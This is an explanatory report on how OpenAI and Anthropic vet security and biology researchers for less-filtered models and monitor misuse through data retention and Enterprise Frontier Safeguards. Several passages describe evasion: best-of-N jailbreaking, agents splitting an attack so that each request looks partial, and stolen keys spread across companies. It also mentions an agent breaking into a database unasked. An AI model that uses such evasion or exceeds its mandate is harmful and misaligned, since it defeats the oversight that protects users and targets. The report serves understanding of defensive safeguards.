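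### Face data, vendors and anonymity

People object to these checks mainly because of the data they must hand over. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's policy, which covers an image of the identity document and the information on it, including the ID number and date of birth. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's new policy also covers facial geometry templates, the measurements software uses to compare faces. Some US states may treat these templates as biometric data with special legal protection, and a customer whose template is stolen can't change their face the way they could replace a payment card.

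Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. Anthropic staff can open the records through Persona's platform when they need to, for example to review an appeal. Persona encrypts the data, and its contract limits how it can use the data.

These protections are meaningful, but a little weaker than Anthropic's statement that it uses the data only to confirm who people are suggests. In April, Anthropic also allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The later help page refers to "fraud prevention partners", so more than one company may be involved. It also drops a sentence saying that Persona must delete the data within limits set by Anthropic. Anthropic still decides how long the data are kept, but neither version gives a number of days. OpenAI's page on organisation verification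 has nothing about retention.

Developers tried to fill this gap by reading Persona's privacy policy. One user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* concluded that Persona could freely pass personal data to its service providers, who could then sell it. Another listed the information Persona might collect, including marital status and tax forms. These were hostile readings by people who weren't lawyers. A general policy probably has to cover every kind of check Persona sells, so the list doesn't show what it collects for OpenAI. Anthropic's contract should also restrict Persona more tightly than a general policy would, though customers have only Anthropic's summary of that contract.

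The worry about leaks is better founded, because code from Persona's platform became publicly accessible earlier in 2026. According to the newsletter SavvyMonk, the code showed that the platform could run 269 checks, compare faces with watchlists and file reports of suspicious activity with federal agencies. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied that the company had any surveillance role and said the exposed material was harmless front-end code, which runs in a visitor's browser. Discord, a chat service that had been testing Persona for age checks, dropped it within weeks of the backlash.

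Song's distinction matters because exposed code is much less serious than exposed passports. The list of features shows what Persona can do for its clients in general, which could be far more than Anthropic or OpenAI asks for. But when an identity company accidentally publishes its own code, people have a reason to doubt how well it protects everything else. If several AI companies use the same vendor, a single successful attack could also affect customers of all of them.

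Another objection is that the checks may be illegal. A user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* cited an Oregon law that limits when businesses can "swipe" driving licences. A business may swipe a licence to confirm the identity of someone who isn't paying in cash, but may not store the personal information afterwards. The law defines swiping as using a device that can read the licence's magnetic strip or barcode, so the objection depends on whether a phone photo counts, which is far from clear. Mike L argued that OpenAI was breaking California's privacy law by collecting more data than it needed, but OpenAI could answer that it needs the data to keep out people it has banned.

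Verified users also lose some anonymity, because the lab can connect their account, and possibly their conversations, to a passport. Anthropic promises not to share identity data for marketing, but will disclose it if required by a valid legal process. This could matter to a journalist or a political activist even if Persona never has a breach.

Paying customers have already given up much of their anonymity. One developer, complaining about GPT-5, saw no need to give OpenAI biometric data when it already had their name and card number and a bank had verified them. The labs' best answer is that a card can be stolen or borrowed. That justifies asking for more evidence when an account looks suspicious, but it is a weaker reason to require a face scan from a long-standing customer who wants to generate pictures.

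Customers can refuse verification, but the consequences depend on the lab. A developer who won't verify with OpenAI keeps the models they already have but may not get newer ones. A Claude user whose account Anthropic has flagged could lose the account by refusing.

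## What must security and biology teams show to get fewer restrictions?

Before OpenAI or Anthropic loosens a model's filters, a security team has to show who it is, what work it does and how well it protects its accounts. Both labs ask for more evidence for work that could do more damage. An individual can get the lowest level of access with an identity document and, at OpenAI, a hardware security key. Only organisations can apply for the higher levels. Biologists have fewer options, and OpenAI considers only selected institutions that already have a contract with it.

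### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, the day it announced GPT-5.3-Codex, because it expected the model's new filters to hinder some legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot in which individuals who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer refusals. Teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

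On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers and offered members in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could, for example, check a compiled program for malware without its source code. Members who wanted the model had to give more evidence that they were defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" for admission and a gradual move to automated checks. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government agencies went through the same vetting as companies, although OpenAI had just demonstrated the model to about 50 federal security staff. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute also got access to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

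GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI didn't intend this first version to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one and instructions for testing it, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and tried it on a local test server.

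### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates at the time. OpenAI had also just delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

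OpenAI tested how often each option completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely helped with these requests. It removed the filters outside GPT-5.6 Sol that can block a request, but the model still declined because of its training. OpenAI designed the test around the kind of work that Red is for, so the figures don't mean that Blue is useless.

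In one test, only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the requested tool, which was meant to get past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Malware that steals login sessions does much the same thing, so with Red, safety depends far more on OpenAI having admitted the right people than on the model's refusals.

Red doesn't always give better results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A team that mostly reviews its own code may therefore have little reason to apply for Red.

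OpenAI has since released newer models and put most of them beyond the reach of Blue. The table shows the position in late 2026:

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary filters, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary filters | Fewer refusals |
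| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI has also changed who can get Red. In August it described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late 2026 individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception. Applicants to either tier may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Signing a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

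### Hardware keys

A vetted account is valuable to a thief, so OpenAI has tightened its login rules as well as its checks on people. From 1 June 2026, individuals who used its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead declare that their own login system resisted phishing, in which a fake page tricks people into giving away their login details. In August OpenAI announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need a hardware security key from 1 September, but it later gave existing members until 1 October.

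A hardware key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is signing in. It works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. OpenAI requires that nobody can copy the credential off the device, so a passkey, the usual replacement for a password, doesn't qualify if it is stored on a phone or in a password manager. The key must also identify its model during registration, and OpenAI currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

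Individuals must have an eligible paid plan and finish this setup before they can start the identity check. If they later turn the setting off or have no qualifying key left, they can lose access. They would then have to verify their identity and apply again, and may be refused. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection. A weaker rule would let a thief skip the vetting by stealing one password, though this one is demanding for a hobbyist.

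The rules can conflict for employees. Advanced Account Security isn't available on accounts that an employer manages, but people who applied to Daybreak as individuals still need it if they belong to a company's ChatGPT Business workspace. OpenAI tells people in this position to contact support.

### Switching Daybreak on

An approved organisation still has to turn on Daybreak, which is off by default. For the API, an owner of the organisation turns on the approved tier in a particular project's settings, and the change can take about 15 minutes to work. The organisation's default project isn't eligible. Developers then use that project's key and select Daybreak in each request. With GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, a request that leaves out this setting gets the ordinary filters.

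For Codex access through ChatGPT sign-in, an administrator turns on Daybreak for a role and assigns that role to the right employees. Each employee must also turn on a setting in Codex before sending a request. For GPT-6 Cyber on the API, OpenAI also requires that requests come from internet addresses on an approved list.

All this is tedious, but a developer cleared to analyse malware doesn't need that clearance to fix a shopping page, and a mistake made with the ordinary filters in place should do less harm. It also lets a company keep Daybreak away from its customers, as OpenAI requires under ordinary Daybreak approval. OpenAI refers companies that want customer-facing use to a separate partner programme.

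### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme used to have a single level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three, and every one includes the more capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it; research into the most severe techniques |
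| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise or the API | Enterprise or the API |
| Users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | The same, plus proof of experience or accreditation that depends on the type of applicant | Proof of authority to test such systems; a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
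| Account security | Multi-factor login; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; new API keys at least every seven days; company accounts and devices; outbound network controls; background checks | The same as Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

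The evidence required for Red Team Access varies between applicants. A company's in-house testing team, for instance, must prove that the company runs a serious security programme. Either a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year is enough. The company must also name the team's lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

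Specialized Access is for a few teams that test flight systems, power grids, transfers between banks and the like. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent, though that rule will mostly catch careless people. The ban on denial-of-service attacks hinders honest testers, since some clients pay to learn how well their systems withstand one.

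From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer permit long-lived API keys. In Anthropic's developer console, it will exclude API keys altogether, as the two higher tiers already do. Anthropic recommends that programs log in through the company's own login service instead of using a stored key. The change addresses a weakness, since the criminals in Anthropic's September report could use one victim's stolen key for about three weeks.

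### A ten-person firm applies for Red Team Access

Suppose that ten people run a penetration-testing firm with no public accreditation. The firm should first check whether it has been named as the finder of a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A recent credit in the firm's own name is enough proof of its work. Otherwise, it needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
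- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm's own website can serve as the public information. For the rest, Anthropic prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a certificate issuer's directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

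An administrator must apply from a developer console or Enterprise account. A ten-person firm might well use the Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it may have to open a console account first. The administrator completes Anthropic's usual business and identity checks, describes the firm's work and declares that its security controls are in place. These controls could be harder for a small firm to meet than the certificates, because they include background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

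Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though reviews are taking longer. While it waits, the firm gets Defense Access if it already qualifies. It could then use Mythos to study malware found on its own network or confirm a suspected flaw in its own software, but not yet to write attack tools or carry out a penetration test.

Even full approval for Red Team Access covers only internal use, which means work on the firm's own code, products and systems, plus any bug bounty research it does independently. A firm that wants to use its access to test clients' systems must register that service separately. It must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Each further service needs its own approval, and a firm that serves clients without approval can be removed from the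 programme.

Even then, the firm's clients don't get access. Its staff may use Claude to test a hospital's network and give the hospital a report they have reviewed, but the hospital can't prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic set a similar limit in August for security products that run Mythos in the background. The limit makes sense here too, because Anthropic has checked the testing firm but not its future clients.

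After approval, an administrator still has to turn on the access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how to create a separate workspace, add the testers named in the application, and assign the programme to it. A firm of ten will stay within the limit of 75 users. Larger companies need to keep track of the total, because every administrator of the organisation counts towards it. If it goes over the limit, every workspace loses access until the total is back within it.

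A firm that Anthropic turns down keeps any lower tier it qualified for and can apply again after seven days. This is more generous than Daybreak, where an applicant who fails the identity check can retry only if the system offers the option.

### Biology programmes

Anthropic took longer to open a route for biologists. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had set up an access programme with the US government and expected to let scientists enrol soon. By the time it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it was inviting researchers to apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program for access to the model's advanced biology abilities. Members of the security programme still face the ordinary biology filters.

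OpenAI has a similar program, but it is less open to applicants. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" with a service agreement, which request an application from their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI calls this approach conservative and admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

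The two fields differ partly in what applicants can show. A penetration tester can pass an exam in breaking into systems, point to published flaws they have found, and produce a client's written permission to attack its systems. Biology has no equivalent certificate that would entitle someone to dual-use answers. A doctorate in virology proves that someone has the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge would also make a malicious person more dangerous. Biologists also cannot produce comparable permission, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect.

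It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to consider the institution as well as the purpose. A university can supervise experiments, control who enters its laboratories and dismiss people who break the rules. A university post can also help to identify a scientist. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a team plan that relies on institutions in this way. Only the head of a research group at an academic or non-profit institution can set up the plan, and once verified, that person adds the other members of the lab. The plan concerns usage and cost rather than looser filters, but a biology programme could also let verified group heads add members. The programme would then depend on how carefully they chose whom to add.

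Relying on institutions in biology excludes some honest people, such as a scientist at a new company that designs drugs entirely on computers, but it seems easier to defend than a similar rule in cybersecurity. An independent security researcher can do a lot of useful work with a laptop, whereas someone who wants detailed advice on growing a virus normally needs a laboratory to do anything useful with it.

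### What the checks can't establish

A passport and selfie are good evidence of who an applicant is. Certificates and client references show that the applicant does the job they claim, and hardware keys make it more likely that the same person is still using the account a month later. None of this is evidence of what the person intends to do. A qualified tester who is in debt or angry with a former employer would still pass every check.

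The checks also don't establish that each test is authorised. An in-house team promises Anthropic that it gets permission before every test, but Anthropic can't see the permission for a test that hasn't happened yet. In OpenAI's React example, GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack even though the request named a live target and included no proof that the user owned it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that wider access would require more confidence about who was using the model, what they were targeting and whether they had permission, but vetting mainly helps establish who the user is.

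Labs also take some of the evidence on trust. Applicants to Anthropic's programme declare that their security controls are in place, but an organisation could be wrong about its own network. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a company with one security engineer would also loosen the filters for everyone else on the plan. Anthropic recommends limiting access to people who need it, but a company can't do this on a Team plan.

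Vetting still discourages misuse, because a professional who abuses the access could lose it, along with their reputation. This should deter someone with a career to protect more than a criminal using another person's documents. Both labs also monitor how members use the models.

Honest users can also cause harm if an AI agent goes further than they intended. OpenAI warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that the model behaves in ways its developers and users don't want, which checking the user does not prevent. OpenAI therefore encourages Daybreak members to keep agents away from sensitive live systems and to turn on a feature that reviews risky actions before Codex carries them out.

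### Who loses out

Independent researchers are probably the most disadvantaged, because neither lab lets individuals apply for the tier that allows penetration testing or exploit development, however skilled they are. Some of them find serious flaws for a living, and a software company may not take a report seriously without a working attack. The lower tiers partly meet this need. Anthropic's Defense Access, for example, allows users to confirm vulnerabilities and is explicitly open to bug bounty hunters. But researchers may find it hard to tell in advance where confirming a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins.

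OpenAI is now stricter with individuals than Anthropic in one important respect. Individuals with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for security work, though Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits for it. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives individuals GPT-6.2 Astra only with the ordinary filters, although OpenAI presented itself in April as the lab with the more open approach. It is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users and for now points them to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

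New and informal businesses also have trouble. A firm founded six months ago by two excellent testers can't show a year-old registration, so it needs an accreditation or a published discovery to get Red Team Access. Self-taught testers may have to pay for exams that teach them nothing. People in some countries can't join Daybreak because OpenAI doesn't offer it in every region. Anthropic's programme is open on Amazon Bedrock only to customers exempt from its data-retention rules, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review the programme normally requires.

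Both labs reply that most defenders don't need the higher tiers. Anthropic points out that defenders can use its generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts without applying for access. OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5 with trusted access could handle the "vast majority" of legitimate defensive work. This is a reasonable answer for a company's security team, which spends much of its time on tasks like these, but a weaker one for people who specialise in attacking systems to protect them.

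OpenAI also argued in April that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Objective criteria would help it avoid that, but Daybreak's current terms leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. It considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company can demonstrate far more easily than an unknown researcher. As with organisation verification, OpenAI will neither explain nor overturn a failed check. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but it lists the evidence it accepts, so a small testing firm has a much clearer idea of what to prepare.

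## What can a lab see of misuse through each access route?

A lab can learn who its customers are by vetting them, but it has to monitor their traffic to learn what they do with the model. It usually knows the most about people who use its own app and the least about people who use a product another company has built on its API.

### One request, five routes

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 which versions of a company's remote-login software have known security flaws. An administrator might ask this before installing an update, or an intruder before an attack. Anthropic's classifiers check the request on arrival, whichever access route it takes. By default, the conversation stays in storage for at least 30 days, but the route determines who holds it and whose name is on the account.

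| Route | Who stores the conversation by default | Whose account it is |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plan | Anthropic | The person asking |
| Enterprise chat | Anthropic | An employee, within the employer's workspace |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | A developer or company |
| Cloud platform | Anthropic or the cloud company, depending on the service | A business |
| Third-party product | Depends on the route its developer uses | The product's developer |

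On a consumer plan, the person typing is normally the person who signed up, so Anthropic can connect a question to their other stored conversations. Subscribers can't negotiate zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version also excludes its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's privacy policy also lets it keep metadata such as IP addresses and device fingerprints, according to the privacy-focused site Stealth Cloud.

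In an enterprise workspace, employees have their own accounts under the company's contract, so a lab can usually tell which employee asked the question. But only the employer knows whether that employee looks after the remote-login software. Anthropic stores ordinary Enterprise chats by default. Its zero-retention agreements can cover its coding agent, Claude Code, on Enterprise plans, but they exclude its business chat product, Claude for Work, unless Anthropic explicitly agrees otherwise with the customer.

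Requests to a lab's own API arrive with an organisation's key. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers Fable, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

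Who holds a cloud customer's records depends on the service. Claude Platform on AWS works like Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic holds the data. With Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company keeps the data. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review, so Anthropic's reviewers may never see a suspicious conversation there.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers can also run Claude inside their own data centres. Anthropic's storage rules apply on every platform that offers its most capable models, so they should also apply in these data centres if Amazon includes those models.

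A third-party product hides the user from the lab almost completely. If a suspicious question comes through a software company's support chatbot, the lab can read it and identify the company from its API key. But if another arrives an hour later, the lab can't tell whether the same person sent both.

### Identifiers for a developer's own users

Developers can help by attaching an identifier for the end user to each request. OpenAI calls this a safety identifier and recommends it, but doesn't require it. The developer gives each person a fixed code, such as a hash of their email address, which is hard to turn back into the address. OpenAI can then see that 40 requests came from the same person without learning who that person is.

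Anthropic has a similar field, metadata.user_id. Companies that pass requests between developers and labs can forward these codes. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Vercel's gateway sends them to OpenAI and Anthropic models even when a cloud company runs the model.

Identifiers mainly protect a developer's other users. If one of a tutoring app's 50,000 pupils keeps asking how to make a nerve agent, OpenAI may first delay that pupil's answers while it runs extra checks. If it is confident that the pupil is breaking its rules, it can block their identifier from its models without affecting the other pupils. Without an identifier, OpenAI may not be able to limit the penalty to one user, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. According to its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI first emails a warning and usually waits seven days before cutting off access.

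OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, which is harsh on anyone blocked by mistake. The pupil can also easily get round a block if the app lets them sign up again with another email address. OpenAI tells developers to prevent this, but many of them know less about their users than OpenAI knows about its own.

The system also depends on developers to label their customers accurately, which a proxy service that resells Claude to distillers has no reason to do. Because each developer creates its own codes, someone who spreads their questions over three apps will normally look like three people.

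### Why checking each request isn't enough

A lab can see some misuse only by comparing several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in August 2026. Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An administrator could have good reasons for either question, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

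The same is true of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. A filter that stops 99% of these prompts would therefore usually fail to prevent the attack, but a system that analyzed all 300 together would easily detect the pattern.

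AI agents also make misuse harder to see because they can divide up a job. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anthropic's September threat report, which describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen login details between sessions, so each agent's requests showed only part of what was happening.

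Stolen accounts are another reason to look at traffic over time. A thief who uses an accounting firm's API key may ask nothing that the filters would block, but might send far more requests than the firm does, at odd hours and about unrelated subjects. Noticing this requires a record of the firm's normal API use.

Reviewers can also use stored traffic to clear people. If the administrator's next ten questions are about installing and testing the update, a reviewer can see that the first question was harmless. That evidence isn't available to a filter that checks only the first question.

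### What zero data retention removes

The lab's live filters still run under ZDR, and the lab has some information afterwards. OpenAI's existing safety systems, for example, give it limited signals about the type of risk they detect. OpenAI could probably notice that one account had triggered a filter 300 times in an hour, but it couldn't go back and read the account's other requests. An attack in which every step looked harmless would leave very little to investigate.

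Zero retention also has exceptions. When OpenAI's systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps it for manual review, even for zero-retention customers, because US law requires it to report such material. Some API features can't work without storage, so a developer who uses them might leave a record despite having a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI keeps data from its Conversations feature until the developer deletes it, and Anthropic does the same with files uploaded through its Files API.

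OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring their own users follow its policies. This is reasonable for a bank that already monitors its staff. It is riskier with a small company whose app is open to the public, which may be one reason OpenAI requires customers to get approval before they get ZDR.

### The dispute over 30-day storage

Anthropic recorded on 2 April 2026 that it had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic to models of that class, on every platform.

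The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, with no way to opt out, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned. A company could keep zero retention for older models, but had to separate that work from its work with the new ones, for instance by creating another Azure subscription. AWS warned Bedrock customers that data would leave its security boundary once they turned on retention for the new models, but under Anthropic's current terms for Bedrock, the data stays in AWS.

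Some businesses supported the requirement. Anthropic's original help page, reposted as *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company, though Anthropic chose these quotes. In September, Stripe also welcomed the new system that would let it keep its logs in its own AWS environment.

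Banks, hospitals and law firms had more trouble. A company that adds a supplier with access to stored data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Some businesses also work under strict rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That overstates the law, which lets companies use outside data processors under suitable contracts.

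In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers" and said it could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system for detecting patterns of misuse while keeping ZDR. A day later, The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had confirmed that his company was building a similar system with more than 100 customers.

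Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal business applications. Some products built on Claude could offer ZDR to eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. But a company that put Fable in a chatbot for the general public couldn't assume that the exemption covered it. This distinction makes sense because a business knows its own staff much better than it knows the public.

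Anthropic kept the storage requirement as the default, although CX Today's headline gives the impression that it had dropped the requirement altogether. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the episode a "big unforced error", given that rivals had kept zero data retention. That seems fair as a judgement about sales, but on safety, OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time could miss serious attacks. Anthropic's mistake was to impose the rule almost three months before it announced an alternative that regulated businesses could accept.

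Commercial pressure probably played a large part in the change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Anthropic could have responded by restoring zero data retention for everyone, which would have been quicker and cheaper than building a new monitoring system.

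### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Under EFS, the customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, such as Amazon S3, and can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these include attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities and signs of stolen login details.

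When the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its cloud storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. The team might find a thief using an employee's account, or an AI agent that broke into an internal database without anyone asking it to.

Anthropic usually operates the checks, but on Bedrock and Google-managed services the cloud company does. The automated systems must read the conversations to check them, but the privacy promise is that no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them, and that neither company keeps a copy after transferring the data to the customer's storage.

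The customer therefore takes over the human review, which suits a bank with a trained security department. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it assumes the customer is honest. An honest company wants to know if an employee or a thief misuses its account, but if the company is a front for criminals, the alerts go to the criminals. Anthropic's live filters and enforcement systems still apply to these customers, and it can withdraw the interim exemption from ZDR customers who misuse it. But because Anthropic has less access to what customers write, it depends more on checking who they are before it admits them.

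Separate storage may also make it harder to spot attacks that involve several companies. An attacker with stolen keys from five businesses could send a fifth of the work through each, and each business would hold only its own part of the evidence.

### Where EFS stands now

Anthropic had opened EFS as a public beta by late November 2026. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses themselves. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) described the beta the next day.

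The beta covers Anthropic's own developer platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Pogorelec reported that Microsoft Foundry would follow soon. The September announcement had also promised support for Claude Enterprise, which isn't on Pogorelec's list. Eligible organisations receive instructions from Anthropic, so a business may not be able to turn on EFS at will.

The 30-day rule still applies to anyone who isn't using EFS or one of the exemptions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule, the three versions each of Fable and Mythos released between June and November. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic lets eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program who already had ZDR keep it until EFS is available to them. These customers can use the more dangerous form of the model, but Anthropic knows much more about them than about an ordinary Fable customer.

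### OpenAI's limits on zero retention

OpenAI had concerns about ZDR before Anthropic introduced its rule. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI warned when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 that its more permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility" uses. It was particularly concerned about customers on third-party platforms, where it knows less about who is sending a request and why.

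OpenAI's restriction was narrower than Anthropic's because it covered only models that refuse fewer hacking requests, while Anthropic's covered every Fable customer. By the end of November, OpenAI had a more specific condition for GPT-6 Cyber. Approved customers must set up Private Safety Processing, the system OpenAI had previewed in August, before using the model with ZDR. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak security programme doesn't include ZDR by default.

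Private Safety Processing resembles EFS in most respects. The customer keeps the content, and automated systems look for patterns across it. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

The main difference is who learns about a problem. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversations if it wants to appeal. This protects better against a dishonest customer than alerting only the customer would. But OpenAI may have to decide whether to cut off a customer without reading what the customer wrote, and an innocent customer may have to hand over confidential material to show it did nothing wrong.

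OpenAI can also exclude particular customers from using ZDR with certain models. In one version, it stores their content in encrypted logs that people can review only if the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI tells the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest businesses but also alerts any customer who is misusing the model.

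### What an alarm is worth

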